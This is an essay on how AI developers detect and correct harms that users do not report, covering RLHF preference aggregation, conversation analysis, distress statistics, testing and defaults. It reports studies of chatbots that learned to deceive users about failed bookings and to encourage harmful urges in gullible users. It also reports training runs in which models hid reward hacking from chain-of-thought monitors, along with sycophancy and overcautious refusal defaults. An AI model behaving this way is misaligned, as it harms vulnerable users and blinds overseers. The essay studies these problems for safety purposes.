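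An earlier study showed that training on ratings can direct harm at the people most likely to reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as to use drugs. Only 2% of the users were gullible and gave high ratings to answers that encouraged these urges. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users but gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change.

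In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give lower ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so training on ratings led it to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of booking.

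Williams and colleagues designed the gullible users to reward bad answers, so the study cannot show how often this happens with real people. But a developer looking only at ratings in the therapy setting would have seen them rise as the chatbot became more harmful. This is worse than the political version of the problem, in which the group that Congress ignores is silent, because the injured users were praising the chatbot.

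### How preference data can hide a badly harmed minority

Ratings can also fail people who know that an answer is bad for them and vote against it. Suppose ten people compare two answers, A and B. Compared with B, answer A makes eight of them better off by 1 unit each and the other two worse off by 10 units each. Choosing A therefore changes their total welfare by

8 × 1 − 2 × 10 = −12

If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, A still wins 80% of the comparisons.

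Many developers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This process is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats the chance that one answer beats another as a function of the difference *d* between their scores:

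chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*))

The score difference that best fits the data makes this chance 80%. Solving for *d* gives ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, so the reward model scores A about 1.39 above B. The difference would be the same if the two people had lost 1,000 units each, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them.

Training can then turn a majority preference into a nearly universal behavior. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for departing from its original behavior. If *k* is the strength of the penalty, training ideally multiplies the odds of A over B by *e*^(1.39/*k*). A chatbot that used to give each answer half the time would give A 80% of the time if *k* is 1. If *k* is 0.1, the odds rise about a millionfold, and it would almost always give A.

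People's choices are not perfectly consistent, and the inconsistency reveals a little about how strongly they feel. Suppose each person's votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own gain or loss in place of *d*. The eight who benefit would then choose A about 73% of the time, while the two who lose would almost never choose it. A would win about 58% of all comparisons and its lead would fall to 0.34, but the reward model would still score A higher. If the two people harmed were not among the raters, nothing in the data would reflect the harm to them.

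Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result behind this example in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A reward model trained without information about who made each comparison ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that each answer would win against the alternatives. They also proved that no method using only comparisons without this information can always recover the ranking by average welfare, even with unlimited data.

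Their own example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This saves most users a small inconvenience, but some poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

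The majority's choice is often fine. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, RLHF ranks answers correctly by average welfare if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. Following the majority is most dangerous when an answer is slightly better for most people and much worse for a few. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, since some people strongly want things that would harm others.

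Later research has tried to measure how much welfare RLHF can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a method's distortion as the highest average welfare possible divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case. They measure each person's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1, and use *β* for how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

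(*β*/2) × (1 + *e*^(−*β*)) / (1 − *e*^(−*β*))

When *β* is 5, this is about 2.5, so in the worst case the best method would achieve only about 40% of the possible welfare. RLHF can do far worse, because its distortion can grow exponentially with *β* when training also keeps the model close to its original behavior. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that does well against any other mix, comes close to the minimum distortion.

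These are worst cases, and RLHF may do much better in practice. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues conclude in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner," meaning it does reasonably well at raising average welfare. They study a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards, and examine what happens when the answers people compare differ from those the model would normally give. But average welfare can be high even when a few people are seriously harmed.

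One response is to train models for individuals or groups instead of for everyone. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this partly because reward models often predict minority preferences badly even when they predict the majority's well. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on everyone's data, then continues training it on data from a minority group. Such training could help the students who need the Pell Grant, if the developer knows who they are. It would not help a tenant whose landlord is the user. Williams and colleagues' chatbot also shows that adapting to each user can make it easier to exploit vulnerable users.

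*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct protection. A developer would estimate how much each person or group gains or loses, then maximize total welfare subject to a limit on the harm to any one of them. In the example, maximizing total welfare without the limit would already rule out A. If the two people lost only 3 units each, A would come out ahead by 2 units in total, but a limit of 2 units of harm per person would still rule it out.

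This requires people to report honestly how much they stand to lose, but anyone who wants to influence the model has a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that some methods remove this incentive. One method picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody can gain by lying. But in the original example it would choose A 80% of the time, for an average loss of 9.6 units. Methods that are hard to manipulate may therefore protect a badly harmed minority poorly, so developers who want to protect such a minority may have to check claims of serious harm another way.

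### How a company differs from Congress

The comparison with Congress is weakest at the stage where a complaint leads to a correction. A company can change an AI model without a majority vote, so OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, whereas even the quick reversal of *Gilbert* took almost two years. In the earlier framework of reporting, hearing and blocking, this means opponents have much less chance of blocking a correction inside a company than in Congress.

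People who benefit from a harmful behavior can still make it harder to correct. Some of OpenAI's staff were responsible for increasing use of ChatGPT, and a less flattering model could work against that goal. Users who like a harmful behavior can also defend it, much as the winners of a court case defend the ruling in Congress. The August protest kept GPT-4o available to paying customers for another six months, even though OpenAI had replaced it with a safer model.

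A company can also lose customers, which changes the collective action problem Olson described. Canceling a $20 subscription, unlike contributing to a lobbying campaign, benefits a dissatisfied customer even if no one else does it. Thousands of customers can therefore put pressure on a company without organizing, so diffuse groups may have more influence over AI developers than over Congress.

Competition for customers helps only those who recognize a problem and dislike it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery made people more likely to return, so competition could make that harm worse. People who are not users have no subscription to cancel and no vote in an AI company. Members of Congress, by contrast, have some reason to care about constituents who never lobby them, because those constituents can vote.

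Complaints can also influence an AI system more directly than they influence a law. A complaint to Congress has no effect unless it persuades somebody to act, whereas a rating can enter the training data and change a model without anyone at the company reading it. Developers then have to decide whose ratings to trust. *Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests using only the choices of attentive users, identified partly by how often they prefer the more powerful of two models. That would remove many careless ratings, but it could also remove the choices of people who sincerely preferred the weaker model, as many of GPT-4o's users did.

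## The case that AI developers can find harms nobody reports

A developer can look for harms without waiting for ratings or complaints. It can analyze the conversations people have with its models, test a model before release, and ask people who have never complained what they think of its answers. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of oversight "police patrols", and it can take much less work for a developer than for Congress. The committee staff Katzmann studied missed most of the significant appeals court rulings in their own fields, whereas a developer can have software sort through a million conversations. If patrols work well, a developer could correct a harm even when the victims are silent or are pleased with the answers that hurt them.

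### Reading conversations without exposing users

Many chatbot conversations are private, so developers need a way to study them in bulk without exposing anyone. *Clio* (2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains, a language model first records information about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar conversations, describes each group, and discards groups with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for instance) or too few users. Another model then grades each description from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

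In 2024 Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were writing text to push websites up search rankings. Each conversation looked innocent on its own, but the pattern broke Anthropic's rules, and the company removed the accounts. Anthropic also used Clio to find conversations that its safety filters had wrongly flagged, including some about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Users can't complain about a flag they don't know about. Both findings helped Anthropic enforce its rules, but neither corrected what Claude's training rewards.

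Later research at Anthropic comes closer to finding the harms that ratings miss. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), searched about 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or replacing their judgment with its own. About 1 in 1,300 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations higher.

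The features that protect privacy also limit what such a system can find. In a sample of a million conversations, a harm that occurs once in 50,000 would appear about 20 times, and a threshold of 50 would hide it no matter how serious it was. A sample of ten million would contain about 200 cases, but the system would group them together only if they were alike in what it recorded. If it recorded what users asked for, bad advice about divorce, taxes and heart medicine would be in three groups, each consisting mostly of good advice.

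Lowering the threshold would catch rarer harms but make it easier to identify people. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that extracts private information from Clio's output despite its protections. Clio's creators also acknowledge that group totals could reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any of its members. Undocumented migrants, for example, might benefit if a developer noticed that its model was giving them bad legal advice, but the same finding could hurt them if immigration officials obtained it.

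### Users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known figures from a search of this kind. OpenAI defined several kinds of distress, measured how often each appeared in ChatGPT conversations, checked its definitions with clinicians, changed the model and measured again. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the updated GPT-5's answers in difficult conversations with those of older models.

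| Possible sign of distress | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

If 0.07% of users is about 560,000 people, then 0.15% is about 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

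Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and that a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 560 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the raw count would be more than twice the true one. OpenAI could correct for this if it knew the detector's error rates exactly. But if it thought the false alarm rate was 0.11% instead of 0.10%, its corrected estimate would be about 18% too low. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. Clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so experts could still dispute which answers were bad even if the detector were perfect.

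The estimates also count people who show signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them. Many would have been unwell anyway, and some may have got useful help. Even so, the figures show how little complaints can reveal about the size of a problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 mental health crises through reporting, but nobody could have worked out from that number that OpenAI would find possible signs of psychosis or mania in hundreds of thousands of users each week.

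The evidence suggests that OpenAI did not start looking until after people had complained, which matters for the complaint view. It was not yet searching for signs of distress when its executives received the worrying emails of March 2025, and it published its estimates two months after Adam Raine's parents sued. It measured its model's improvement against a version of GPT-5 released on August 15, so the changes it described in October reached users after the lawsuit. The post doesn't mention the lawsuit, and the clinicians' work may have begun before the parents sued. Most likely, outsiders raised the alarm, and OpenAI's own search then showed how large the problem was and whether the new model handled it better.

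That search led to changes in ChatGPT's objectives. OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. It also revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to make clear that a model should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress.

### Tests before release

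A developer can also look for a harm before anyone has suffered it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model. Google tests for these because they would be catastrophic, not because victims have come forward. Developers devote a good deal of effort to disasters that have never occurred. This is probably the clearest difference from overrides, since Congress rarely has a reason to act on a ruling that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

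Tests for less dramatic harms often come from past failures. The tests OpenAI used to approve its flattering update of April 2025 did not include one for sycophancy. In October it announced that its standard tests for future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. A complaint can therefore have a lasting effect, because the developer will check every later model for the same problem even if nobody complains again.

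High scores on such tests can exaggerate the improvement. In an automatically graded test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about mental health, GPT-5's compliance with OpenAI's standards rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by almost 90%. In actual use, failures in such conversations fell by an estimated 65%. The two figures need not match, given the test's difficulty, but OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and built the automated grader. People whose problems don't resemble any of the test cases may see less improvement, or none.

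### An error no user could have reported

Some errors occur during training, before a model has any users. In October 2026, Google disclosed that it had accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning during a training run (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*).

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to check for "reward hacking," which means getting a high score through a shortcut. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. Google's penalty for hacking should have applied only to what the model did, but it also covered the reasoning, so the model could avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts.

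*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's full report. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 of every 100 hacks to about 46 of every 126, while the reasoning appeared to become more honest.

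In a similar run where the penalty did not depend on the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released, so no user could have complained. If the model had reached the public, users who read its reasoning would have found less to complain about than before. Google could detect the problem only because it checked the solutions separately from the reasoning. A developer that monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model had improved.

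OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes with models they released. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* describes how OpenAI's reward signals depended partly on models' chain of thought (CoT) during some reinforcement learning (RL). A new automated system found the error, which affected several models from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects harder to measure. It said it would improve its internal processes. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

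*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that the same kind of error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and counts this as at least Anthropic's second such incident. These cases support the claim that developers can find errors without receiving complaints. They also show that an error can persist through several releases until someone builds a tool to look for it.

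### Asking people who have not complained

Polls can reach people who would never write to a company. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants could submit proposals and vote on one another's. Anthropic trained a small model on principles drawn from the popular proposals, and a second model on principles its own staff had written. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

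The experiment also led Anthropic to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, a model it released to the public in 2024. Many participants had supported a principle about accommodating people with disabilities, and disabled users did not need to campaign for the change.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), more than 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people disagree. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time on average. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

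An average of 80% could hide a group that strongly disagrees. If nine-tenths of participants agreed with the Spec 85% of the time and the rest agreed only 35% of the time, the average would be 80%. Small groups may also be missing from the sample. About 0.07% of ChatGPT users may show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and a random sample of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including none of them. OpenAI also required participants to read English and chose the prompts itself, so a harm it had not thought of was unlikely to come up.

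OpenAI used participants' rankings and comments to draft changes to the Spec, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model. In at least one case, a human researcher inferred from a conversation that participants would value an answer that recognized indirect signs of suicidal intent, and the automated method missed this. Two months later, OpenAI added language on indirect signs of suicide risk to the Spec, but it presented this as part of its work on distress, so the survey may not have been the reason.

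OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, including changes that LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes as concerning political content, and postponed or rejected others. There can be good reasons not to adopt a proposal, since participants judged individual answers and did not have to consider, for instance, whether a permissive rule would help someone spread propaganda on a large scale. But the company still decides which public preferences become rules.

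Revisions of these documents are usually hard to trace to a particular source. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) credits "external feedback and our continued research," while *Our approach to the Model Spec* mentions users' needs, new capabilities and public feedback. When OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026, its main explanation was that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. When Anthropic replaced Claude's list of principles with fuller explanations in January 2026, it similarly said that a model should understand why it ought to behave in certain ways. These general reasons for a new approach don't show whether a particular change began with a complaint, a poll or an internal test.

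### Estimating what goes unreported

City governments have a similar problem with fallen trees and potholes. If a city receives few reports from a neighborhood, the neighborhood may have few problems, or its residents may seldom report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to tell the difference without sending inspectors to every street.

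Their method uses repeat reports. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree exists. How quickly other people report the same tree then indicates how readily residents report trees of that kind. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the estimated rate is

reports per problem per day = further reports ÷ total days of observation

The average wait from when a problem appears to the first report is 1 divided by this rate. In the invented example below, two neighborhoods have reported the same number of problems.

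| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported at least once | 50 | 50 |
| Further reports of the same problems | 100 | 40 |
| Total days of observation after the first reports | 500 | 600 |
| Estimated reports per problem per day | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| Average wait for a first report | 5 days | 15 days |

Suppose also that every problem would disappear by itself after 20 days. The chance that nobody reports a problem in that time is *e*^(−20 × rate), or about 2% in Northside and 26% in Southside. Northside would then have had about 51 problems and Southside about 68. A city that counted only reported problems would conclude that the two neighborhoods had the same number.

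The main technical difficulty is deciding when to count. Researchers can't start when the tree falls, because nobody recorded that, so they start just after the first report. The end point matters too, because if they always stopped just before the second report, they would count no repeats however quickly residents reported the tree again. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate remains valid if the end point depends on the reporting rate only through the reports that have already arrived. Researchers can therefore stop counting when the city inspects the tree, even if the city inspects trees with many reports sooner.

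Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York between 2017 and 2020, and to more than 900,000 reports about roads and water in Chicago. They checked their estimates using storms, because they knew roughly when the storm damage had occurred. Residents of downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems about three times as fast as residents of Queens. Reports in New York came faster in neighborhoods that were denser, richer, whiter and more college-educated. New York's parks department is using the estimates to reduce these disparities.

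The study also provides some of the evidence on severity that research on overrides lacks. People reported hazardous problems considerably faster than minor ones, as pluralists would expect. But after Liu and colleagues accounted for the type of problem, reporting speed still differed between neighborhoods, depending on who lived there.

An AI developer could not copy the method directly, because several neighbors can see the same fallen tree but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. The developer would have to treat a recurring behavior, such as the same wrong advice about a benefit program, as the incident and recognize that differently worded complaints describe it. It would also need to know when each version of the model was in use. Reports should be independent too, and complaints on social media often are not. When one user posts a ridiculous answer, thousands of others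 may go looking for more, which would make people seem much more likely to report errors than they usually are.

A developer has an advantage over a city because it can look for the behavior in its own records. Suppose bad benefits advice appears in 10,000 English conversations and draws 20 complaints, while the same advice appears in 2,000 Swahili conversations and draws one. English speakers would then be four times as likely to complain about each bad answer, and the developer could give more weight to complaints in Swahili. But the accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the developer can recognize bad advice in both languages.

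Two separate searches can also give a rough idea of how many kinds of error nobody has found. If users report 60 kinds, testers find 50, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 15 = 200, of which 105 are on neither list. This assumes that the errors users notice are no easier for testers to find than other errors. But obvious errors will tend to be on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

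Neither technique can estimate a harm that produces no reports and that no tester would recognize. Someone eventually reported every tree that Liu and colleagues studied. A tenant who never learns that a landlord used a chatbot to reject her application will not make even a first report.

### Who decides what to look for and what to fix

Developers find only what they decide to look for. Cheng gives the recent example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. This ability could make the model harder to monitor, but people did not know about it when Google released the model because the test for it did not exist yet.

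This objection weakens as searches become broader and cheaper. A developer could let outside researchers, advocates for the poor or consumer agencies propose tests, and run them even if it expects to find nothing. Testing can also protect people who never use the product. For example, to check for discrimination against tenants, a developer could give a chatbot pairs of rental applications that differ only in the applicant's surname. With about 1,600 applications from each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the chatbot recommended one group 50% of the time and the other 45%. The test would take a few hours, while a comparable study of legislative overrides would need more than a century of Supreme Court rulings.

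Commercial pressure is harder to overcome, because it can affect what a developer does after finding a harm. In the month OpenAI published its distress estimates, the head of ChatGPT was urging employees to increase daily use. Ignoring a public complaint embarrasses a company, but if it finds a harm privately and does nothing, outsiders may never know. Measurement can also create legal risk, since a company that has counted its injured users can't easily claim it didn't know about them. That risk is a reason to fix the problem, but it may also discourage companies from counting. Publishing results and letting outsiders examine them, as OpenAI did with Redwood Research, reduces this danger, although OpenAI chose what to share.

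Some of those a model affects, such as animals and future people, cannot report harm or answer a survey. A farmer may follow a chatbot's advice on how to house animals, for example. People can write tests on the animals' behalf, and AnimalHarmBench, published in 2025, uses thousands of questions to test whether models' answers encourage harm to animals. Future people are harder to protect, because a developer would have to predict a harm that may take decades to appear and decide how much it matters. Both groups still depend on advocates to raise the issue, much as prisoners did in Congress.

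### Defaults that favor people who cannot object

When a developer can't tell which of two behaviors is right, it could choose the one whose victims are more likely to speak up if it is wrong. This approach adapts Elhauge's proposal for courts to AI development, where corrections can be much faster.

Suppose a developer is unsure whether a chatbot should treat gaps in a tenant's employment history as a sign of unreliability. If the chatbot refuses to consider gaps and this is a mistake, landlords will notice and complain, and the developer might correct it in 10 days. If the chatbot counts gaps against applicants and that is the mistake, it might take 300 days for anyone to find out. Let *q* be the chance that refusing is the mistake. If both mistakes do equal harm per day, the expected harm is proportional to

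refusing: 10*q*

counting gaps: 300(1 − *q*)

Refusing does less expected harm unless *q* is above about 97%. Better patrols would weaken the case for refusing by default. If the developer's own tests could find the harm to tenants in 40 days, the threshold would fall to 80%, and the developer could more often follow its best guess about which behavior is right.

The threshold also depends on how much harm each mistake does. If refusing by mistake did 20 times as much harm per day, because it inconvenienced a great many landlords, the threshold in the original example would be 60%. Refusing may also harm people who don't complain. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medication will annoy doctors, who can say so, but it may do more harm to someone who can't afford a doctor and gives up. A developer that wants to use this kind of default therefore needs to estimate who reports errors.

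Complaints about a default don't prove that it is wrong, either. Landlords might object to losing a convenient but unfair way of sorting applicants. If the developer gives in whenever enough customers object, the default will protect tenants only until enough landlords complain.

OpenAI already uses something close to such a default. It sends some sensitive conversations to a safer model, even if the user chose a different one. Users it switches unnecessarily can notice and object, as some who preferred GPT-4o did in September 2025. People in a mental health crisis are less likely to complain that OpenAI failed to switch them.
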